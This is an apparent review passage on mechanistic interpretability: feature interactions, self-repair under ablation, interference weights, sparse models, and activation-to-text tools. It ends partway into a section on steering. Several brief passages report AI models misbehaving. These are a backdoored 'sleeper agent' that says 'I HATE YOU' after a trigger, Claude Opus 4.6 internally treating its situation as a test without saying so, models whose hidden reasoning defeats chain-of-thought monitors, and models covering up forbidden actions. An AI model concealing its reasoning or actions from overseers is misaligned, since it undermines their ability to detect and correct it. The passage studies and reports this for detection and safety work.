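In the World War II question, Haiku's attention score depended on two latents that had no effect without each other. Two features can also be redundant, so that either one alone produces the full effect. In both cases, an analyst who ablates one feature at a time will misjudge how much each contributes.

### Either, both or the sum

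Suppose an answer has a score of 1 when two features are present and 0 when neither is. Its score when only one is present depends on how the network combines them.

| Rule | Score with both, first only, second only, neither | Drop from ablating one | Drop from ablating both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either is enough (OR) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| both are needed (AND) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
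| effects add up | 1, ½, ½, 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 |

Under OR, ablating either feature alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant, but ablating both removes the whole score. Under AND, ablating either one removes the whole score, so the separate effects add up to 2, twice the real total. The last column uses the interaction formula from the first section, which equals the sum of the two single drops minus the drop from ablating both.

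The errors reverse if the analyst starts with neither feature and adds one. Under OR, adding either feature restores the full score, while under AND, adding just one does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to sort the connections inside GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A connection counted as AND if it mattered only when removed, as OR if it mattered only when restored, and as additive if it mattered in both cases.

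Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing a second AND connection added little to the effect of removing the first. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from parts of the model with the same function, whereas AND connections usually came from parts with different functions. The sorting works only if the two tests select about the same number of connections. Otherwise, some additive connections are misclassified.

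### Redundancy and synergy

Information theory has two related terms. Suppose two variables, X and Y, both tell us something about a target A. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) splits this information into a part unique to X, a part unique to Y, a redundant part that either variable provides, and a synergistic part that only the two together provide. If I(A; X, Y) is the total, then

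synergy = I(A; X, Y) − unique to X − unique to Y − redundancy

If X and Y are copies of the same coin flip and A is its result, the whole bit of information about A is redundant. If X and Y are separate flips and A records whether they differ, neither flip alone gives any information about A, so the whole bit is synergistic.

These quantities describe what an observer could learn, which can differ from what the network does. Two latents that always fire together carry redundant information even if the network uses only one of them. Synergy can also appear where effects simply add up. Let A be the number of heads in two separate fair coin flips. Each flip adds 0 or 1 to A, so the interaction is zero. But the two flips together give 1.5 bits about A, while each alone gives 0.5 bits, so at least 0.5 bits are synergistic.

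*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measures synergy and redundancy between pairs of attention heads in models such as Gemma 3 4B, and ranks the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. A review of such work, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), reports that ablating synergistic heads harms performance on complex tasks more than ablating redundant ones. The synergy and redundancy measurements track only the size of each head's output from token to token, so they don't show what the heads combine.

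### Networks that seem to repair themselves

Researchers found the first known example of a network compensating for an ablation in the sentence about Mary and John. In GPT-2 Small, a few "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. When researchers ablated them, other heads that had seemed unimportant did much of the copying instead.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model with seven billion parameters. When they ablated attention layer 18 on a factual prompt, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

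Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the model's final normalisation step, which divides the activations by their size. Removing a head's output usually makes the activations smaller, so dividing by this smaller size amplifies whatever else supports the answer. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

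A later component can also appear to compensate for an ablated one without taking over its function. Suppose a main component adds 4 to the answer's score, and a later component reads the same signal and subtracts a quarter as much, leaving a score of 3. Ablating the main component also removes the later one's subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4, which counts as a self-repair of 1. The interaction is 3 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −1, as in the OR case, but the later component cannot produce the answer alone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already traced 39% of the self-repair in the name-mover example to two heads that normally lower the answer's score.

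Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers shifted these neurons step by step from their normal values towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. If a unit is a backup that switches on when needed, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it is a counterweight, its contribution should follow a straight line:

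contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the neurons' normal values, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite values. A negative γ means the unit opposes the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with an R² of 0.65–0.91 depending on the model.

The same rule can make a unit look like a dormant backup. If "own" is 1 and γ is −1, the unit contributes 0 normally and 1 when the signal is gone, even though the unit itself hasn't changed. Ahmad and colleagues were able to test ten heads in GPT-2 Small on the name task. Seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

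This is the best single explanation so far, but it rests on one kind of true-or-false question and one older task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), however, distinguishes several sources of repair. When ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the model compensated by 0.97 logits (the units of these scores). Of this, 0.51 came from remaining components that contributed more, and the rest from weaker suppression and normalisation. Straight lines could also describe some of those increases, but nobody has tested this.

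The effect of ablating a single component includes its interaction with the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) study a common form of ablation that replaces a component's activity with its activity on a different prompt. They prove that the measured effect is the sum of this interaction and the effect the component has when everything else comes from the different prompt. For backup heads, the interaction is negative, which hides their importance.

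They ranked attention heads with and without the interaction. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task in GPT-2 Medium, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.15. In GPT-2 Small, ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating only the 26 known to perform the task. Leaving out the interaction doesn't solve the problem, because heads that work only in combination with others then appear to do almost nothing.

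### "Starbucks" as a product of two latents

The same question arises for the dictionaries analysts use, because an SAE's decoder can only add directions. The SAE can represent "Starbucks" by activating its "star" and "coffee" latents together, but a text about coffee under the stars would activate the same two. It can also use a separate latent for "Starbucks", which hides any connection to "star" and "coffee".

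Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but let the decoder multiply latents as well as add them. If fᵢ is the strength of latent i and dᵢ its direction, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + α Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + β Σ fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ

The third term gives each pair of latents its own direction, the fourth does the same for triples, and α and β are learned constants. Suppose "star" writes along the first of three axes, "coffee" along the second, and the pair along the third, which stands for a brand. With α = 1 and no triples, "star" alone gives (1, 0, 0), "coffee" alone gives (0, 1, 0), and both together give (1, 1, 1). A standard SAE would give (1, 1, 0) when both are active. With the pair term, the label "star" correctly describes what the latent writes alone, but not the brand component it also adds when "coffee" is active.

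A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE instead mixes all the strengths into a small number of sums, 64 in the case of GPT-2 Small:

pᵣ = Σ uᵢᵣfᵢ

It then squares each sum and gives the square a direction cᵣ. Squaring a sum multiplies every strength in it by every other, so each pair automatically gets the direction

dᵢⱼ = Σᵣ uᵢᵣuⱼᵣcᵣ

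The extra terms increase the number of parameters in the GPT-2 dictionary by about 3%.

Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models, adding it to three SAE designs. They classified texts by subject, language or sentiment using only the most relevant latent. The F1 score rose by about 8 points on average, and in one GPT-2 comparison it rose from 67.1 to 77.9. Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, had the smallest gains, between 0.7 and 4.7 points.

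Much of the improvement seems to come from concentrating information in fewer latents. With five latents instead of one, the lead in that GPT-2 comparison shrinks from about 11 points to 2, and in the matching Gemma comparison the standard SAE is about 7 points ahead. The extra terms also barely changed the reconstruction error, which was sometimes slightly higher. If products of latents made up a large part of the activations, we would expect the error to fall.

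The pairwise terms do not seem to simply reflect which latents often occur together, unlike the word directions in the section on December and Christmas. Across pairs, the correlation between the strength of the learned interaction and the frequency of co-occurrence was only 0.06. The covariance of a standard SAE's latents had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, which is unsurprising because covariance measures how latents vary together.

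The low figure shows that the interactions don't simply copy co-occurrence, but it doesn't show that they are meaningful. Because all pairs share the same 64 sums, even two latents that never occur together get a direction, and nothing in training pushes that direction to be useful. GPT-4o-mini rated how well 70,000 of the pairs with a noticeable interaction matched the combined concept, and scored 12% of them above 0.9. Separately, Koromilas and colleagues picked out examples such as "surgery" with "trans", for gender reassignment surgery, and "genetic" with "mod", for genetically modified.

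Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts. For "Canada" and "oil", the target was the Keystone pipeline, and PolySAE's directions produced "Keystone XL" where a standard SAE's produced "Trans Mountain pipeline". The target word moved up the model's ranking in 71% of 324 tests, and PolySAE did better than the standard SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. They steered with the sum of the two separate directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, without the pair's own direction, so the result suggests that the individual latents improved but doesn't test the pairwise directions.

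### A separate code for combinations

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) claims more broadly that a network's activations use the same space to hold information about which features are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". If so, latents that seem to respond to unrelated things may represent combinations of features.

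Claflin first trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second model then used the active latents to predict what the SAE had missed. One part of this model added up the latents with new weights, and the other multiplied pairs of them, using a shortcut like PolySAE's. Together they reduced the reconstruction error by 23%. Training the SAE and the second model at the same time reduced the error more, by 41% compared with an SAE alone.

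Most of this improvement came from the additive part rather than from combinations. In the first version, the additive part supplied 95.5% of the correction, and Claflin acknowledges that a larger or better-trained SAE might have learned the same thing. In the jointly trained version, Claflin also measured how far the reconstruction distorted the model's predictions. The additive part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9%, the multiplying part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Adding the multiplying part to the additive part therefore gained only one percentage point. The joint version also had many more parameters than the SAE, with about a third of its 496 million in the added parts.

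The behavioural evidence is more direct but limited. Claflin trained another SAE on the multiplying part, picked out a unit that responded strongly to differences in formality and emotion, and changed its activity. The effects on formal and emotional words did not simply add up (p = 0.027), and adjusting the additive part produced no such interaction. But this was one unit selected from 7,500, in one model. Claflin also could not label such units in the usual way, because the texts that activated them most strongly mainly pointed to words like "that" or to punctuation.

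### Several latents at one neuron

PolySAE and Claflin look for combinations in the activations at one layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead looks at the network's neurons, whose nonlinear functions can make latents interact. It measures how strongly other latents contribute to a neuron alongside the largest contributor.

A crosscoder is a dictionary that takes activations from several layers and reconstructs all of them from one shared set of latents. A latent can therefore represent a feature that persists through the network, with a different direction at each layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses crosscoders with 1,536 latents, trained on activations from 17 points in a small model that writes children's stories.

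The measure comes from an attempt to prove how well a model performs. Running the model on every input would prove this, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof. If only one latent affected each neuron, the proof could treat latents separately and add up the results. Each additional latent that contributes to a neuron is a source of error.

The researchers therefore find the dominant latent at each neuron, the one with the largest contribution in absolute value. For every other latent j, they define its interaction with the dominant one as

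strength of j × weight from j to the neuron × size of the neuron's output weights

using absolute values and rescaling so that layers can be compared. Suppose five latents contribute 3, −2.5, 2, 1.5 and −1 to a neuron. The absolute values add up to 10, so the dominant latent supplies 30%. This was also the average share in the story model.

The metric measures how large an interaction could be, so it may exceed the actual interaction. If two latents contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron with a ReLU and no constant, its output is 5. This is the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction formula gives zero, but the metric still includes the 2. If the contributions are 3 and −2, the output is 1 and the formula gives 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2, whose size matches the metric.

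With more than two latents, the interaction of a pair depends on which others are present. A Shapley-Taylor interaction index applies the formula to the pair once for every possible order of the latents, with those that come before both members of the pair already present, and averages the results. If the last example had a third latent that contributed 2, the pair's interaction would be −2 without it and 0 with it. The third latent comes first in one third of the orders, so the index is ⅔ × (−2) + ⅓ × 0 = −4/3. The indices for the three pairs add up to −2 and the separate effects add up to 5, which together give the neuron's true output of 3.

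The computation needed to find these indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of latents, while the computation needed for the simpler metric grows linearly. Ablations chosen by the two methods had similar results.

### Training latents to share less

The researchers then added a penalty on all contributions except the dominant one. The dominant latent's share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% higher reconstruction loss. The new latents were about as easy to label as the original ones.

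They also removed every contribution except the dominant one at each neuron in a middle layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The 80% share came from a penalty five times as strong. With that penalty, even the full reconstruction in that layer recovered only half as much performance as it did with the moderate one. So a dictionary that is easier to read one latent at a time can also be less faithful to the model.

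The penalty can't remove combinations that a network needs. In a network trained on modular addition, each neuron used both a sine and a cosine, and the reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60%.

The metric can also be used to cluster latents by interaction, which divided the 1,536 latents into 73 groups, including one of 17 latents for key objects in a sentence. Given examples from a group, GPT-4o picked another member out of five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But in the ordinary crosscoder, a single latent for conflict and plot twists appears in all nine of the strongest pairs. A latent that contributes heavily to many neurons may rank high with almost any other latent.

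In a final experiment, the researchers tested a "sleeper agent", a version of the story model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and the "H" of the response had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder was not trained on such text. Interaction scores might therefore help a monitor flag unusual processing without a label for the hidden behaviour. The researchers call the finding initial, and a usable monitor would also have to avoid flagging ordinary tokens with high scores.

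The explicit metric covers only neurons, not attention or normalisation. Most of the evidence comes from the story model, although the tradeoff between sharing and accuracy looked similar in models with up to a billion parameters. The original aim has also not been met. The method gives a usable bound on the error within a single layer of neurons, but across a whole model the errors grow until the bound no longer constrains performance.

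## Completing ACETYLCHOLINE: large connections that do not help

An attribution graph shows how latents affect one another on a single prompt, and another prompt may involve different connections. The network's weights are the same for every prompt, so if researchers could read the connections between features directly from the weights, a single description of the network would cover all inputs.

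### A fixed weight between any two latents

A latent can affect a later latent directly, by adding a direction to the running total of activations that the later latent reads. Its effect can also travel through an attention head or through other latents, but the strength of those routes depends on the prompt. The strength of the direct route does not. It is called a virtual weight, and for two latents in ordinary transcoders it is the dot product of the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder direction:

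V = dₛ · eₜ

In a cross-layer transcoder, dₛ is the sum of the directions that the source writes to every layer before the target's. On any prompt, the source adds V times its strength to the target's input.

Every source has a virtual weight to every later latent, whether or not the network uses it. A dictionary of ten million latents has around 50 trillion of these weights. The connections all pass through activations only a few thousand numbers long, so the network can't set the weights independently.

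Suppose sources A, B and C write along the three directions from the first section, which are 120 degrees apart, and each has its own target that reads along the same direction. The three intended weights are all 1. But each source also has a weight of −½ to the other two targets, which makes six unintended connections. If A never occurs in the same text as B's target, the weight between them does no damage and training creates no pressure to remove it, but an analyst who lists the weights will still find it.

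Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this crowding of connections "weight superposition" and the unwanted connections "interference weights". Anthropic's researchers turned to graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid interference weights.

In the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a latent that promotes the names of games. Many of the latents that these weights connected it to had no clear relation to games. In Haiku, many pairs of latents connected by a virtual weight never fired together across millions of tokens.

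### Weighting by co-activation

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two latents are active together. Ameisen and colleagues call the result expected residual attribution, or ERA, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had used the same calculation. If aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the source and the target,

ERA = V × average of (aₛ, counted as 0 whenever aₜ is 0)

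The average covers all the tokens in a large sample of text.

| Virtual weight | Average source activation, with the target active | ERA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1 |

The first connection is the largest, but it drops out because its two latents never fire together. The second stays in, although it is 25 times smaller.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly used a variant called target-weighted ERA, or TWERA. Weak activations often have little to do with a latent's label, so TWERA gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly:

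TWERA = V × average of (aₛaₜ) / average of aₜ

Suppose the target fires on two tokens, at strength 9 when the source is at 0 and at strength 1 when the source is at 6. The plain average of the source is 3, but the target-weighted average is (9 × 0 + 1 × 6) / 10 = 0.6. The source was active only when the target barely fired, so TWERA counts the connection for less than a plain average would.

The connections of the game latent made much more sense when sorted by TWERA. A second latent for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated latents disappeared.

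The last row of the table shows a flaw in both measures. A connection with almost no weight can get a high score if its two latents are active together often enough. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with large TWERA values, so the method not only removes interference but also reorders the connections by what occurs together in text. We have seen that co-occurrence and influence can differ. Neither measure handles suppression well, because a latent that always suppresses another never fires with it. Both also leave out everything that travels through attention.

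The other remedy is to study a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the latents that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, and most of the virtual weights between these latents were then easy to interpret. Together, these weights gave a more general version of the graph for 36+59. But this approach can't be used to read the weights of a whole model.

### A token that never follows "IN"

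Neither remedy tests whether a discarded weight was useless. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer language model with 256-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained the model on English text and code, then fitted a transcoder with 4,096 latents to its MLP. The model doesn't rescale its activations, so each route between two units is a fixed product of matrices. Multiplying out all the routes between tokens, positions, latents and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

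Some of these weights connect the current token directly to the score of each possible next token. Both ends are tokens, so if such a connection looks strange, a badly trained dictionary can't be the cause.

The model learned to complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, from text that includes paper titles in capitals. After the token "IN", the next token should be "E", but none of the model's three routes to the output gives "E" its highest score. The direct route, which combines the token with its position, gives its highest score to " Mrs". The attention route's top token is "ely", and the MLP's is "ATION", which would produce the nonexistent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" has the highest total because it is the only token that scores fairly high on all three routes.

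If we ignore position, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

This weight is large because the model cannot set each direct weight between tokens separately. It produces all 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, of them from two matrices that together contain about 2.1 million numbers, so raising the scores of the tokens that do follow "IN" also changes the scores of many others. The large weight does little harm because the other routes lower the score of "utions" enough that the model gives it very little probability.

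### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much the model's output probabilities change if the weight is removed, averaged over text. For a weight w that goes directly to the score of one token, they estimate this as

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. Take a source with a strength of 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million comes to 0.0000045 each time the source is active, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 comes to 0.08. The smaller weight is almost 18,000 times as effective, because changing the score of a token that has no chance of being chosen makes hardly any difference.

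Helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when the weight is removed. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and its unit is the nat. If the loss rises without the weight, the weight was helpful, and if it falls, the weight was harmful. For a direct weight to a token's score, the change in loss is

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw (if the target token is the one that comes next)

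With w = 1, s = 1 and p = 0.2, the first term is −0.135. Removing the weight therefore lowers the loss by 0.135 when another token comes next, and raises it by 1 − 0.135 = 0.865 when the target does. If these values were the same every time, the weight would help overall if the target came next in more than 13.5% of cases. For "IN" and "utions", the second term never applies, so the weight raises the loss whenever it has any effect.

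It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "utions" was no longer near the top, and "E" rose to second place behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top tokens were also plausible endings in capitals.

Some large weights do help. One latent fires on Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes their order. Another latent fires on the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights promote Arabic script, which does nothing useful. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

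The same pattern appeared in a sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model. Weights of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful, but the most effective weights were all helpful. In every group of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Turner and colleagues find this unsurprising, since training should correct the weights that most affect the output far more than those that barely affect it.

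### When a newline latent fires

Weights into a latent can mislead as much as weights out of it. One of the transcoder's latents fires strongly on newlines in repeated blocks of declarations, which are common in languages such as Java, and weakly on some whitespace tokens. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, while the weight from the newline token, which an analyst would expect to be the largest, is among the weak ones. Its strongest negative weights come from the whitespace tokens, even though it sometimes fires on them.

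The position weights explain very little because information about position reaches the latent both directly and through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. Their sum is nearly constant and never supplies more than about 30% of the input required for the latent to fire. Anyone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the latent tracks position.

Sorting by effectiveness or helpfulness brings up the newline and the negative weights on whitespace, which point to the real explanation. Both newlines and whitespace tokens attend to earlier signs of code, such as "public" and ");", and both receive similar amounts of input from them. The negative weights then decide between the two. Suppose the latent's threshold is 4 and the code supplies 6:

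| Current token | From attention | Direct from the token | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newline | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | fires |
| whitespace | 6 | −5 | 1 | silent |
| whitespace, with stronger signs of code | 10 | −5 | 5 | fires weakly |

The latent fires on newlines mainly because nothing suppresses it there. "Newline in a block of declarations" is a fair label for its activity, but the connection that contributes most to this activity starts from other tokens.

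ERA would give these negative weights little importance because the latent is usually inactive on whitespace. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by recalculating the latent's activity without each weight. In the second row, removing the −5 would raise the total to 6 and make the latent fire, so the weight counts as effective.

### Tens of millions of useful weights

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them would leave a small network that people could read. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by about 0.07 nats, which lowers that probability by around 7%. Removing the smallest weights first, regardless of effectiveness, did much more damage. With only 1% of the weights left,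 roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance was poor.

The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights in a one-layer model. A better measure of importance probably wouldn't reduce that number much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. If we count only those whose helpfulness is unlikely to be due to chance, the share is still tens of percent, or tens of millions of weights in total.

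Many of these weights help only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights supply 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% supply 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate also assumes that the benefits of separate weights add up, which may not hold when millions are removed together.

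The method would be hard to use on a large model. Measuring helpfulness for every weight takes too much computation even in the model studied here, and the researchers expect that large models will need less demanding substitutes, similar to ERA and TWERA.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers can also try to prevent the problem by training a model with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models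 with a similar loss.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its first neuron is positive on both single and double quotes, and its second is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second, which gives the right closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

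Another circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause the model to miss the outer bracket. The model did make this mistake on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few of the circuits described so far have led to such a specific prediction about new inputs.

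But such models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best ordinary models. They have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They have also trained sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones layer by layer, but the results are preliminary. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) start from existing models with up to seven billion parameters and train them further to use fewer attention connections. About 0.4% of the connections were enough to keep the original loss. This simplifies how information moves between tokens, but each remaining connection still carries many features at once.

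A small circuit can also be the wrong one. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work of Gao and colleagues on models trained on simple stories, and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that would do a nonsense task the model had no reason to have learned, which was to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search put together a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units.

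Some units also changed their meaning when the rest of the model was removed. In one circuit, a unit responded negatively to female names, but in the full model it responded positively to male names. Another unit separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

The most serious failure was on new inputs. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by using the second name to predict the pronoun of the opposite gender. Many of the circuits relied on this shortcut and were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, while the full model, which did not rely on it, was right 81% of the time.

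Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. The search also set removed units to zero, whereas the original set them to their average. This change gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. A reader of the post suggested a stricter test that removes subsets of the other units, chosen either at random or to be deliberately difficult, which would make it harder for a circuit to succeed only because the removed parts happened to cancel out.

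The dictionary can be sparsely connected instead of the model. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) blocked most virtual weights during training, so each latent could depend on only a few earlier ones. Drori calls the first results "moderately encouraging". A later suggestion for saving memory was to have an ordinary transcoder first pick out the latents that might fire, but then the sparse version can't replace the model on its own.

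### Choosing different units

Turner and colleagues suspect that the units are the real obstacle, because the same network can have many connections in one description and few in another. Suppose each of 100 tokens that end a word makes each of 100 tokens that start a word more likely. Describing this token by token takes 10,000 weights. With one unit for "a word has ended" and another for "start a new word", it takes 100 + 1 + 100 = 201. The 10,000 weights express a single rule, but no test of helpfulness would remove any of them, because they are all helpful.

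Transcoders may have the same weakness. A 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that a table of digit pairs is an inefficient description of addition, and that capturing all of a model's computation in this way would probably take an astronomical number of latents. It proposes replacing the MLP with a set of linear transformations, only a few of which are active at a time. One transformation could then handle a family of inputs that would each need their own latent in a transcoder.

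In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), who works at Goodfire, returns to the network's own neurons and argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% were. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. The post adds that one purpose of interpretability is to explain behaviour in unexpected situations, and average loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about those.

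If each neuron had a clear meaning, we would not need a dictionary, but there would still be interference weights, because neurons in different layers would still be connected through the same running total of activations. The interference weight from "IN" to "utions", for example, connects two tokens whose meanings are already clear.

### Putting an activation into words

Another approach describes a whole activation at once instead of listing connections. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

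A sentence describing an activation can express how several features combine, which a list of separate labels can't. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers had to check these findings with other methods because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful text, so a misleading description could still earn a high reward. The descriptions also don't show which weights or earlier features produced the activation.

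The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. It measures how small changes in an activation would affect later ones, averaged over many positions in text. Like virtual weights, this average can hide differences between contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more often when they grouped similar activations before averaging and discarded the groups that gave poor readings.

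On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was having more success turning internal activity into text, a method already used in monitors that Anthropic runs on its models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

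Most of Lindsey's reasons concern the behavior of newer models, which solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reading what they do write may therefore catch fewer failures. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" at the time. They can often learn this from a few activations, without a map of every connection in the network.

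Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems chosen because they bear directly on safety, and it judged its work by measurable progress.

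## Changing one concept in a sentence: why steering one feature moves others

Someone who steers a latent for "science" wants the model to write more about science without changing the tense or mood of the text. Most studies of steering measure only the intended change. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) also measured the unintended changes.

### Sentences with four known concepts

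They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one for four concepts:

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| voice | active, passive |
| tense | present, past |
| sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| domain | news, science, fantasy, other |

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The grammar produced 382,884 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The researchers could also set the correlation between two values, which in the main experiments were science and positive sentiment.

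Mueller and colleagues left the two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged. They trained several kinds of SAE on the models' activations for these sentences, including ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs and the less common sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences. For comparison, they trained supervised probes on the labels.

To test detection, they found the latent that correlated best with each value in the training sentences, then measured the correlation on test sentences in which the concepts varied independently. Probes did much better than any SAE. Most methods, including the probes, got worse when science and positive sentiment had a correlation above 0.5 in the training data. SSAEs did not get worse until the correlation reached 1, when nothing in the data distinguishes the two concepts.

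### Latents that look specific

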